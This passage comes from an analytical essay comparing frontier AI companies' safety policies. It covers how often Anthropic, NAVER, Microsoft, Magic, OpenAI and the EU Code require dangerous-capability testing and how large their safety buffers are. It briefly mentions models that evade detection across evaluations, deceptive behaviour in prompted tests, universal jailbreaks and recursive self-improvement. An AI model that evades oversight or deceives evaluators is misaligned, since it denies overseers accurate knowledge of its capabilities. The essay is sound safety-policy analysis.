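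The missing techniques are more concerning because they are simple. One was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before it answers. Another was best-of-N, in which the model makes several attempts and the tester keeps the best. A model that succeeds on 20% of single attempts will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 89% of the time. Anthropic thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low, and said in the announcement that the techniques might have produced "slightly better" performance. But the 2023 design had a safety margin of only 1.5-fold in the worst case, and weak elicitation reduced it.

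Of the four lapses, the one over the buffer bears most directly on whether the 2023 design worked, and it is the only one Anthropic left out of the announcement. In one domain, which Anthropic did not name, its techniques could not predict the buffer confidently, so staff relied on what the company called "empirical observations and rough predictions". For that domain at least, nobody could say whether a model that just missed the warning level was sixfold below the danger level, and the calculation that made a fourfold interval safe lacked a measured value for the buffer.

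Anthropic concluded from the review that it needed more flexibility in its policies and a better process for tracking compliance. In version 2.0, it therefore promised an outside review, about once a year, of whether it had followed its main procedures, but not of whether the outcomes were safe. A reviewer could find that a test was three days late, but could no longer find that the buffer was too small, because the policy no longer gave a figure for it.

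### Why Anthropic made the changes

Anthropic said it extended the time limit because testing every three months had forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and over work on better methods. This was a change of emphasis from a year earlier, when Anthropic's *UK AI Safety Summit* presented frequent testing at regular intervals as one of the two main parts of the company's policy.

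The argument is reasonable if the extra time makes the tests much better. Anthropic estimates that post-training enhancements increase capability threefold a year, which means about a further 1.3-fold in the three extra months. The longer limit is therefore worthwhile only if better testing reveals at least that much capability that a rushed test would have missed. This is quite possible, since the rushed tests left out chain-of-thought prompting, but Anthropic did not estimate how much the extra time would reveal.

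Anthropic said it dropped the sixfold figure because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently exactly how large a buffer a model needs. It still described making such predictions as an aspirational goal.

This is a strong argument against claiming to have measured the buffer. A buffer in units of compute is the ratio between the compute at which a model becomes dangerous and the compute of the model that staff are testing. They know the second number. To find the first, they would have to know what test score corresponds to danger and how quickly scores rise with compute. If a score rises by *k* points with every doubling of effective compute, a model that scores *S* has a buffer of

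*b* = 2^((*D* − *S*)/*k*),

where *D* is the score at which a model becomes dangerous.

Suppose a model scores 40, and scores rise by 10 points per doubling. If danger begins at a score *D* of 66, the buffer is about sixfold. If *D* is 56, the buffer is threefold, and if it is 76, the buffer is twelvefold. A 10-point disagreement about *D* therefore doubles or halves the buffer. A steeper slope also shrinks it, to fourfold if *D* is 66 and scores rise by 13 points per doubling.

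Staff can measure *S* directly and estimate *k* from several models of different sizes. But they cannot determine *D* from a test score, because it depends on what people could do with a model in the world. Experts can guess at *D*, and trials with human participants can narrow the range, but confirming it would require a model that had already become dangerous. Researchers could then use earlier, weaker models to calculate how much warning the test had given. That would be too late for the threshold in question, although it might help to calibrate a test for the next one.

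This also explains why Anthropic could keep the fourfold interval when it dropped the sixfold buffer. To apply the interval, staff compare two existing models, so they need only the scores and the slope.

But Anthropic's argument does not show that a company can do without a margin. The interval still lets the next model grow almost fourfold, whether or not anyone can measure the distance to the threshold. The usual response to an uncertain distance is to allow for the worst plausible case. In the example, staff who thought *D* might be anywhere from 56 to 76 could plan for 56 and a threefold buffer. With 1.2-fold growth during the tests, they would have to test at every 2.5-fold rise instead of every fourfold rise. They would need only a defensible lower limit for *D*, not its exact value.

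Under Version 2.0, a Capability Report could include a lower limit for the buffer, and the officer could shorten the interval to match. Anthropic did not require either step, and it kept the default interval at fourfold while saying that it could not confidently predict the margin that made that interval safe.

Anthropic argued that the lack of a measured buffer posed little risk for the time being. It said that "capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale" at present, though quantitative predictions might become necessary later. This is hard to reconcile with the company's warning about emergent capabilities five months earlier. Rough predictions are good enough while models are far below every threshold, as they probably were in 2024. They become less adequate as models approach one, and without a measured buffer it is hard to know when that has happened.

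### Six months near a threshold

A model that is already close to a threshold can cross it between tests six months apart. Suppose a model is 1.5-fold below the threshold and post-training enhancements are worth threefold a year. It would reach the threshold after about 4.4 months without any new pretraining. A test at three months would find it still below the threshold, but a test at six months would come about seven weeks after it had crossed.

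Anthropic's own forecasts for Claude 3 Opus also suggest that a model's position relative to its thresholds can change considerably in half a year. If the 30% chance of crossing the autonomy warning line within three months also applied to the following three months, the chance over six months would be about 51%. Crossing a warning line does not mean that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability.

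The limit is also long when progress is fast. In an appendix, Anthropic estimated that effective compute had risen about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. This figure is the product of 4.2-fold growth from larger training runs, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and 3-fold from post-training enhancements. The third factor was an informal estimate, and all three are averages over several years.

At this pace, the first two factors together produce a 3.4-fold rise in six months, which is not enough to trigger the fourfold rule. Post-training enhancements, which the compute measure does not count, multiply that by 1.7. When the six-month limit triggers a test, the total rise is about 5.9-fold, almost all of the old buffer. After a month of testing, it is about eightfold. With a three-month limit, the figures would be 2.4-fold when the test is triggered and 3.3-fold after a month of testing.

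This comparison somewhat overstates how much protection Anthropic gave up, because the company had not applied the old three-month limit to new models in training. The six-month limit was an additional trigger for evaluating those models, and it lengthened the interval only for models already in use.

If progress accelerated, the fourfold rule would become the first to trigger. Anthropic set one of its thresholds at the point where AI caused two years of average progress in one year, or roughly a 1,000-fold rise in effective compute. At that pace, if all three factors sped up equally, the compute measure would reach fourfold after about 3.4 months. After a further month of testing, models would have advanced about 13-fold, counting post-training enhancements. The fourfold rule therefore makes testing happen sooner when training speeds up, but the gains it leaves out can still be large.

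The officer's power to order a full assessment at any time is the main safeguard against these problems. Unlike a fixed time limit, this power works only if the officer notices the acceleration and acts on it.

### The autonomy checkpoint and the updates of 2025

Version 2.0 also moved the danger level for autonomy. The 2023 policy, read literally, had set it at the same score as the warning. Anthropic now treated the ability to do software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours as a "checkpoint". Reaching it would prompt further evaluation and faster work on safeguards. The company had concluded that such abilities, at the levels it first considered, did not need ASL-3 safeguards.

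The threshold was now the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. This gave Anthropic a warning level clearly separate from the danger level, which the old policy had lacked. It also raised the danger level, and Anthropic did not estimate the distance between the two levels.

That distance matters because a model that went from below the checkpoint to above a research threshold within one interval would do so before staff had begun testing for that threshold. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which took effect on March 31, staff could rule out the research thresholds by showing that a model was below the checkpoint. They would begin testing for the thresholds themselves by the time a model reached the checkpoint.

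Version 2.1 kept the interval and the time limit but split the research threshold in two. A model reached the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, and the higher level if it could cause the 1,000-fold acceleration. The company also added a second CBRN weapons threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes such help as raising a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state bioweapons team.

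These additions gave the company something to measure a model against once it passed the first threshold. Before the additions, the company had promised to check such a model against ASL-4 thresholds that it had not yet written. As with OpenAI's two levels in biology, though, the lower CBRN threshold concerns novices and the higher one trained teams, so a model might not reach the lower one first.

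Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. It explained that dangerous capabilities do not naturally come in groups, and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0* had compared the system to "building the airplane while flying it", since Anthropic would have to act on some parts before it could specify others, but it had at least required the company to specify each level one step ahead. Under the new promise, Anthropic could define the next threshold while a model was already crossing the current one, which might leave no time to place a warning test below the next one.

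None of these versions set a threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic promised to investigate the risk and to test models before or after release, so a large jump in hacking ability would not by itself have required stronger safeguards.

Version 2.2, from May 14, 2025, again left the testing rules unchanged. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic argued that the CBRN danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a method of getting past a model's safeguards on almost any question) than from theft. Later that month, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4. The fourfold and six-month rules remained in the policy until February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote it around regular risk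 reports.

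## Anthropic's 2026 policy, with risk reports every three to six months

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the fourfold rule and the six-month limit on testing. Anthropic now promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous its models are and why it thinks their benefits justify the risks. This schedule limits how out of date the public's information can become, but not how much a model can improve before Anthropic tests it.

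Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | February 24 | Replaced the testing intervals with Risk Reports and weakened the commitment to pause |
| 3.1 | April 2 | Redefined the threshold for accelerating AI progress |
| 3.2 | April 29 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews |
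| 3.3 | May 26 | Redefined the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, and changed the rule for extra analyses |
| 3.4 | July 8 | Redefined the acceleration threshold again and let reports stop at an earlier "coverage date" |

Version 3.4 was still the latest on November 6, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* (UA.News) reports that Anthropic was by then considering another update, on keeping human control over frontier model development.

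### What Anthropic publishes, and when

A Risk Report covers every model Anthropic has released. It also covers unreleased models the company uses internally if they could pose significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports, either because they are misaligned or because they automate research. At a minimum, Anthropic includes any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. For each model, the report gives test results, describes the safeguards and estimates the remaining risk.

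Until July, a report had to cover every model Anthropic had released by the day the report was published. Under version 3.4, it covers the company's models as of a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic said this would make it easier to write thorough reports without adding recent changes at short notice.

Anthropic also promises an extra analysis between reports in two situations:

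- It releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.
- It determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than every model it has already analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

Each report must include evaluations of the models it covers, but the policy does not specify how often staff must run them or at what stage of training. In the earlier example of a 90-day run that ends at a twelvefold increase, both of Anthropic's older policies triggered a test on day 30, while version 3.4 requires no test during the run.

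In practice, Anthropic still assesses models when it releases them. In February, just before the rewrite, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Anthropic also assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 against the acceleration threshold in a system card dated November 9, which Zinner (2026) cites in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

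The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has a section on a review before internal deployment. If Anthropic does this review consistently, it catches a dangerous model earlier than a release test would. The commitment is fairly soft, because the policy lets Anthropic depart from the safeguards described in a Risk Report as long as it discloses noteworthy departures, usually in the next report.

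Anthropic published the first risk report with version 3.0 of the policy in February and apparently the next in August, an interval at the long end of the three-to-six-month range.

### Calendar intervals and compute intervals

A calendar interval requires checks on a fixed schedule, however much the model has grown, whereas a compute interval requires a check after a set amount of growth.

The table compares the two at yearly growth of ninefold and of 81-fold, the figure Anthropic uses to illustrate a doubled rate of progress. The last row accounts for the delay between a report's coverage date and its publication. If a report's information is already 30 days old at publication and the next report comes six months later, the information the public has from regular reports is seven months old by then.

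| | At 9× a year | At 81× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time until effective compute has grown fourfold | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Growth in three months | 1.7× | 3× |
| Growth in six months | 3× | 9× |
| Growth in seven months | 3.6× | 13× |

At the slower pace, the six-month schedule requires more frequent checks than the fourfold rule. The two are equal when effective compute grows 16-fold a year, which is fourfold every six months. Anthropic's 2024 policy had both a fourfold rule and a six-month limit, so below that pace the 2026 policy left the timing of checks roughly unchanged. Above it, the fourfold rule that Anthropic removed would have triggered checks first.

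Anthropic could compensate for one doubling in the rate of progress by reporting every three months instead of every six. Capabilities growing 81-fold a year would rise threefold in three months, the same as in six months at ninefold a year. If the rate doubled again, to 6,561-fold a year, the company would have to report every six weeks to keep the rise at threefold. The policy doesn't tie the choice of report date to the pace of progress, so the company wouldn't be obliged to report more often in either case.

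By the same arithmetic, the sixfold buffer of 2023 covers a six-month interval only while effective compute grows less than 36-fold a year (6 squared). For a seven-month interval, the limit falls to about 22-fold. A developer that sets its interval by the calendar is therefore implicitly forecasting the speed of progress.

Calendar intervals do have an important advantage in that outsiders can check them. Anyone can see whether six months have passed since the last Risk Report, but checking the fourfold rule would have required effective-compute figures, which Anthropic did not publish for Claude 3 Opus, for example. This is a good reason to add a calendar limit to a compute limit, as Anthropic had done before, but a weaker reason to drop the compute limit.

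### How much the extra analyses help

The analyses between reports are meant to catch jumps that the schedule would miss. They could work well for a large, obvious jump in a released model, because Anthropic publishes the analysis at release. Small gains also add up, because the company compares each new model with those it has already analysed.

The word "significantly" is hard to apply because the policy puts no number on it, whereas the 2024 policy gave figures for "notably more capable". At 81-fold yearly growth, an extra analysis would be due after 1.9 months if "significantly" means a twofold rise, and after 4.4 months if it means a fivefold rise. At ninefold yearly growth, a fivefold rise would take 8.8 months, and the next regular report would already have appeared by then.

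The timing is looser still for internal models, because the 30 days begin when Anthropic determines that the model poses significantly greater risks, which may be well after staff start using it. If Anthropic takes two months to make that determination and then uses the full 30 days, the analysis appears three months after staff start using the model. At 81-fold annual growth, the company's models could have advanced another threefold by then.

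UA.News, relaying a TechCrunch article on Anthropic's share prospectus, reports that the company acknowledged it had not always immediately noticed significant acceleration in its model development and might again fail to notice in time.

Anthropic also finishes training internal models much more often than it publishes Risk Reports. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models, known to outside reviewers as Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. The August report discusses Model 2. The next regular report could come as late as February 2027. Until then, Anthropic would have to publish something about Models 3 and 4 only if the rule for extra analyses required it.

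Outside review also took time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on November 5 and assessed the models as they stood on July 15. METR agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed what it called Anthropic's early warning threshold. Between those dates, effective compute would have roughly doubled if it grew ninefold a year, and almost quadrupled if it grew 81-fold a year.

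The revisions opened another gap in the rule for internal models. In version 3.0, the rule applied to significant risks covered by any of the policy's thresholds, including those for biological and chemical weapons. By version 3.4, it applied only to misalignment and automated research. This makes sense if the main danger in biology comes from customers, who can't use an unreleased model, though someone who stole the model could still use it.

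### A threshold for the speed of progress

A calendar interval becomes less safe as progress speeds up, so a developer that uses one needs to notice acceleration. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for this, meant to detect the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better systems, which then speed up the work further. Anthropic has defined the threshold in three ways since February.

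In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress at the average 2018 to 2024 pace into one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. Doubling productivity could speed up progress by much less, because researchers may still have to wait for computing time to run their experiments.

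Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) settled on the rate of improvement. It also gave two ways to reach the threshold. Either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or there was "dramatic acceleration", meaning that:

- Anthropic observed or expected AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI;
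- the automation of research was plausibly a substantial cause, so that the trend could lead to even greater acceleration.

The April definition compared progress with what it would have been without AI help, which created a new problem because Anthropic could cross the threshold even if progress had not sped up. Suppose capabilities had been improving at a pace equivalent to ninefold growth a year, and that without AI tools the pace would now have slowed to threefold, perhaps because new computing capacity was scarce. If the tools kept it at ninefold, one year's progress would equal two years' progress without them (3 squared is 9), and Anthropic would have crossed the threshold.

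Anthropic decided in July that this case should not count. If other factors keep slowing progress as much as AI speeds it up, there may be no reason to expect the overall pace to rise. Version 3.4 therefore adds a comparison with the fastest pace Anthropic has observed without significant AI help over at least three generations of models. In the example, capabilities would now have to improve at a pace equivalent to 81-fold growth. Anthropic must also consider further acceleration likely, whereas the April version required only that it be possible.

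The July definition is closer to what Anthropic wants to detect, and part of it is easier to measure because past progress is already on record. But it gives less warning of a jump caused by the end of a shortage of computing capacity. If the shortage in the example ended, the underlying pace could return to ninefold while AI still doubled the rate of progress. Total progress would then rise from ninefold to 81-fold, perhaps within a single reporting interval, and Anthropic would not have crossed the threshold beforehand.

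Speed is also harder to measure than a level of capability because it requires observations over time. The Indian Express reports that METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research and estimated that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Even with a year of data, the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. If Anthropic's illustration of ninefold growth described the earlier pace, that range would mean 5-fold to 22-fold growth in six months.

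The estimate also depends on which models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that the system card for a recent Haiku model put the speed-up at about 1.7, and that including newer internal models raised it to about 1.9. From released models alone, one could argue that there had been a single step up and no lasting change in pace.

The words "or expect" in the definition are important because measurements of speed lag behind events. Anthropic relied on them on November 10, when it said in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold based on future models and its overall rate of progress, as Zinner reports. The day before, Anthropic had judged in its system card that Mythos 5.2 itself was below the threshold, with some uncertainty. Both statements can be true, because the threshold now describes the pace of a whole company's research,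 which no test of a single model can establish.

When a model crosses the threshold, the reporting interval stays the same, but Anthropic plans stronger security and comprehensive logs of its AI development work. It must also get an outside review of any Risk Report that covers such a model if the public version omits important information. The reviewers see an essentially complete text, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The public may still see little of the evidence. From a separate study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

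Anthropic has considered adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, but had not done so by version 3.4 of its policy. The policy also no longer includes the 2025 entry-level researcher threshold, although a separate threshold covers models that could sabotage important work inside an AI company.

### The argument over the rewrite

Anthropic's main justification is a collective-action problem. In its earlier policies, it promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other companies did, but the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If Anthropic paused while others trained and released models with weak protections, the least careful developers would determine how fast the industry moves, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The company conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough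 to prepare for. It therefore separated what it would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do.

The company also found its thresholds less clear in practice than it had hoped. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) gives the example of biology, where the available tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one. This made it hard to win public agreement on the thresholds as red lines. Meanwhile, the American government had shifted its focus to competitiveness, and strict federal regulation seemed unlikely in the near term.

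These are serious arguments about pausing, but they are much weaker as reasons for removing the testing interval. A company can test its models at every fourfold rise without having to pause while its rivals continue. Unlike a buffer, the interval also doesn't depend on knowing where danger begins.

Critics concentrated on the pause. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released one that was comparable or better. The policy itself commits the company to delay development and deployment in two situations:

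- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the acceleration threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The delay lasts until Anthropic can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to develop one, can make a strong argument for its safety. Anthropic then delays until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

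Neither commitment applies in a close race where at least one rival has weak protections, the case that worried Anthropic. Neither applies to a model that has reached only the thresholds for weapons. Both require strong evidence about competitors, so Anthropic may continue when it is unsure about them. Its 2024 policy treated uncertainty about a model as a reason for stronger safeguards.

Thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, which will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another's commitments. The post credits the company for admitting the change openly, and reports the opposing view of Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the rewrite and considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake. A second Thezvi post with the same title calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set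 of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time and most of its requirements amount to making a strong argument.

Some observers quoted by TuttoTech worry that risk could now rise gradually without setting off an alarm, which is probably the most important objection for capability jumps. Under the old rule, a series of modest gains eventually added up to a fourfold increase and forced a full test. Under the new policy, Anthropic also compares models with earlier ones, but someone there has to decide that the difference is significant, and the result is a published analysis rather than a halt.

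Anthropic stated in version 3.1 of its policy that it could still pause in circumstances the policy didn't cover, and would strongly consider doing so to make its models safer. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that chief executive Dario Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A pause in releases does not necessarily stop training or internal use. It also means fewer releases will trigger an extra analysis, so the public will depend more on the regular reports and on Anthropic's own judgment of its internal models.

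## Other companies' policies and the EU Code of Practice

Other companies have tied their tests to the calendar, to stages of development or to a benchmark score. NAVER, Microsoft and Magic each published a concrete rule, but none gave a figure for its safety buffer. In the European Union, a Code of Practice from July 2025 requires developers of the most capable models to allow a safety margin but lets them choose its size.

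### Three rules and the jumps they let through

NAVER, a South Korean internet company, came closest to Google's first design. In its original framework, NAVER (2024) aimed to evaluate frontier systems every three months, or sooner if their performance rose sixfold. It suggested using the amount of compute as an indicator of performance.

If effective compute grows steadily at ninefold a year, the three-month limit triggers every test, and compute rises about 1.7-fold between tests. The sixfold rule would trigger first only if growth exceeded 1,296-fold a year (6 to the fourth power). It matters more for a single large training run. In the earlier example of a 90-day run that ends at twelvefold, it triggers a test on day 45, when the next quarterly test might still be weeks away.

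The sixfold figure is hard to apply, though. A benchmark score of 20% can't rise sixfold, so NAVER would have had to rely on its other indicator, raw training compute. If raw compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, as in Anthropic's illustration, effective compute has risen 36-fold by the time raw compute has risen sixfold. NAVER also applied the schedule only to loss of control, the risk that AI systems escape human direction. For misuse, such as help with biochemical weapons, it considered each system's purpose. By METR's count, NAVER's framework had no capability thresholds, and so it had no buffer.

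NAVER's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), published on July 7, contains neither the quarterly rule nor the sixfold rule. The company now assesses services instead of single models, because its products combine several models, some of them from other developers. If a service is in a high-risk field and has a high expected impact, NAVER assesses it before launch and runs further evaluations afterwards. This approach is reasonable for a company that mostly builds products, but the framework no longer specifies a gain in a model's capability that triggers a test.

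Microsoft tests its models in two stages. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), staff ran general benchmarks, in areas such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, during and after pretraining, before deployment, and then at least every six months. If a model showed "frontier capabilities", staff assessed its skills in weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous work in more depth, and were to repeat that assessment at least every six months too. In its February 2026 revision, Microsoft kept the six-month benchmark check but now repeats the deeper assessment only after a material change in the model's risk profile, for example if customers can now fine-tune it. Microsoft said the change aligned with "emerging industry standards".

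The framework doesn't specify how many tests staff run during pretraining. In the twelvefold run, one test at the halfway point would split the growth into a sixfold step and a twofold step. Testing on day 26 instead would make both steps about 3.5-fold.

The word "frontier" creates a larger gap in Microsoft's policy. The 2025 version defined frontier capabilities as a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one general skill, or performance beyond the frontier in most general skills. Suppose the best model from any company is at 100 units, the danger level is 80, and Microsoft's last fully assessed model was at 10. A new Microsoft model at 90 would be a ninefold jump for the company and past the danger level, but it would not need the deeper assessment because it would be behind the frontier. The 2026 version uses the phrase "frontier capabilities" without defining it.

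Microsoft's autonomy levels refer to hours of human work, which makes it possible, unusually, to estimate a buffer roughly. A medium-rated model can do software tasks that would take a person a few hours, and a high-rated one can do general tasks that would take multiple days. If these mean three hours and two eight-hour days, the high-level tasks are about 5.3 times as long. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubled every four months, it would grow 2.8-fold in six months, so deeper assessments at the old six-month interval would find a model at medium before it reached high. However, Microsoft can deploy a medium-rated model under its ordinary requirements, so the rating doesn't oblige it to prepare for the next level.

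METR reports that Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, checks at the end of a training run whether a model has scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems. If it has, Magic must add a full system of dangerous-capability tests to its policy before it develops models much further or releases them. Magic has promised to halt development if those tests aren't ready.

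Outsiders can easily verify a fixed score, but a test at the end of a training run detects a capability jump only after it has happened. If scores rise by 10 points with every doubling of effective compute, a run that increases effective compute twelvefold takes a model from 49% to about 85%. A programming benchmark also probably gives better warning of risks from cyberattacks and AI research than from biological weapons, which Magic's policy also covers.

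METR's template for developers behind the frontier includes a partial remedy. The developer sets conservative benchmark thresholds and forecasts how much training compute its models would need to exceed them. With such a forecast, Magic could predict before a run that the model would pass 50% partway through, and plan a test for that point.

| Company and rule | Rise between tests at 9× a year | Rise between tests at 81× a year | Largest step in a 90-day run that ends at 12× |
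|---|---|---|---|
| NAVER (2024), every three months or at sixfold | 1.7× | 3× | 6× |
| Microsoft, every six months and at stages of development | 3× | 9× | 6× with one test halfway |
| Magic, at the end of each run | No limit | No limit | 12× |

G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, avoids the problem of evaluation intervals by relying on other developers' tests. If its model scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than an outside model that evaluators have found definitively below a threshold, G42 presumes its own model is too. This works for a capability jump of any size if the benchmarks track the dangerous skill, but only for a company that stays behind its competitors.

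### What the EU Code requires, and when

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations). Companies can comply with these duties by following the Code of Practice or by other means. The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. The experts who chaired its drafting assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have such models, according to their statement on EU Artificial Intelligence Act, a website about the law.

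METR's comparison quotes the main rules on timing:

- Developers run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at "appropriate trigger points" throughout a model's life. They can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, the computing used to run the model, or the access and tools that people and models have.
- They carry out a full risk assessment before placing a model on the market. They repeat it if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for accepting the risk.
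- If a model is among a company's most capable on the market, the company reassesses it and sends an updated report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these rules, at least every six months.

The six-month rule guards more against gradual capability gains than against jumps between model generations. A model already on the market improves mainly through post-training enhancements, which Anthropic estimates amount to about a 1.7-fold improvement in six months. Each new model gets a full assessment before it reaches the market, but until then only the lighter tests have set trigger points.

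The developer decides how far apart those points are. In the twelvefold run, a company that tests at every fourfold rise has its first result around day 30, while a company whose only trigger is the end of pretraining waits until day 90. The Code lists both kinds of trigger. The lighter tests also don't have to meet the Code's standards for rigorous evaluation, which include state-of-the-art elicitation, so a model may be more capable than their results suggest.

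The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) leaves out key performance indicators, which would have set measurable targets, and strengthens the reporting duties instead. It also says that companies and other interested parties should not expect such indicators in the final text. The final list of trigger points mentions training compute but gives no multiple.

The Code requires developers to define measurable tiers of capability for each risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so a company always has a next threshold in place. Anthropic had dropped a promise to do this from its own policy. The Code does not fix the distance between tiers. The wording for the safety margin is equally open, and METR's (2025) template for frameworks that follow the Code uses the phrase "appropriate safety margins".

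Another provision, which could do more to limit jumps, allows a developer to continue developing a model only if the risks are acceptable. If the developer can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, it must take measures to keep them acceptable before continuing. This warning is measured in time, and METR's template includes a section for estimated timelines to higher tiers.

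When a developer sets both its interval and its warning in months, the pace of growth cancels out. Let *G* be the yearly growth in effective compute, *t* the interval, *s* the time that testing takes and *w* the advance warning, all in years. The buffer must satisfy

*G*^(*t* + *s*) ≤ *G*^*w*,

which reduces to *t* + *s* ≤ *w*. A company that tests every six months and needs a month for the tests must foresee a crossing seven months ahead, whether effective compute grows ninefold or 81-fold a year. The difficulty is in the forecast, which has to anticipate any acceleration. The Code also leaves "soon" undefined, and a company that took it to mean two months would have too little warning for a six-month interval.

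### How OpenAI turned the duties into a schedule

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which has the same title as Microsoft's policy, is the company's public account of how it meets the Code and California's frontier AI law. It operates alongside the Preparedness Framework.

| Duty under the Code | OpenAI's version |
|---|---|
| Lighter tests at appropriate trigger points | It may run them "from time to time", for example when it releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risk has materially changed |
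| Full assessment before a model goes on the market | It runs automated tests before deployment and considers further evidence, such as attacks by human experts |
| New assessment if the case for accepting the risk weakens | It reassesses the model and updates its report as appropriate, for example after further post-training or a serious incident |
| Updated report at least every six months | It decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models |
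| Safety margin | It applies "appropriate safety margins" and gives no figure |

OpenAI considers an update unnecessary in three cases: the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update, a more capable model is due within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe or safer under an appendix to the Code. Small gains still count cumulatively toward a material change, because OpenAI compares the model with its state at the last update. The exception for an upcoming release is riskier, because if that release slips by two months, the existing report could be nine months old. If post-training enhancements raise effective compute threefold a year, the current model's effective compute would by then have risen about 2.3-fold.

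None of OpenAI's example triggers is a fixed amount of compute or time. Between releases, a lighter test happens only if somebody suspects a change, so the largest possible jump between tests is a whole model generation, as under the second Preparedness Framework. In some cases the document covers models that OpenAI uses only internally, but only for risks from models getting around oversight. It therefore wouldn't cover a large gain in an internal model's knowledge of biology until the model was released.

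OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a much lower threshold than the thousands of deaths Anthropic wrote of in 2023. The lower threshold doesn't make the warnings come earlier, because the second and third tiers for cyberattacks and biological weapons largely repeat the High and Critical levels of the Preparedness Framework.

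OpenAI calls its tiers for loss of control exploratory. One criterion for the second tier is that a model can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. Testers can't depend on an evaluation to reveal that ability, so they need to act on earlier signs. The first tier describes some of these, including deceptive behaviour in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios.

OpenAI's only example of a safety margin is that it has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule this out. Like Anthropic's 2024 rule, this helps when test results are uncertain, but it gives less protection against a model that improves quickly after testing clearly below the threshold.

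California's law requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify. This requirement covers internal models that rules triggered by release miss, but it only requires developers to summarise existing assessments.

### Whether an open-ended duty limits a jump

As written, the Code limits capability jumps less tightly than Anthropic's 2023 policy or Google's 2024 framework did, since readers could calculate a maximum jump from the figures in those documents. It is probably stricter than the same companies' current voluntary commitments. Both companies have removed figures from their own policies, but they can't remove the Code's requirement for a margin. A company that stopped following the Code would have to show in some other way that it complied with the law.

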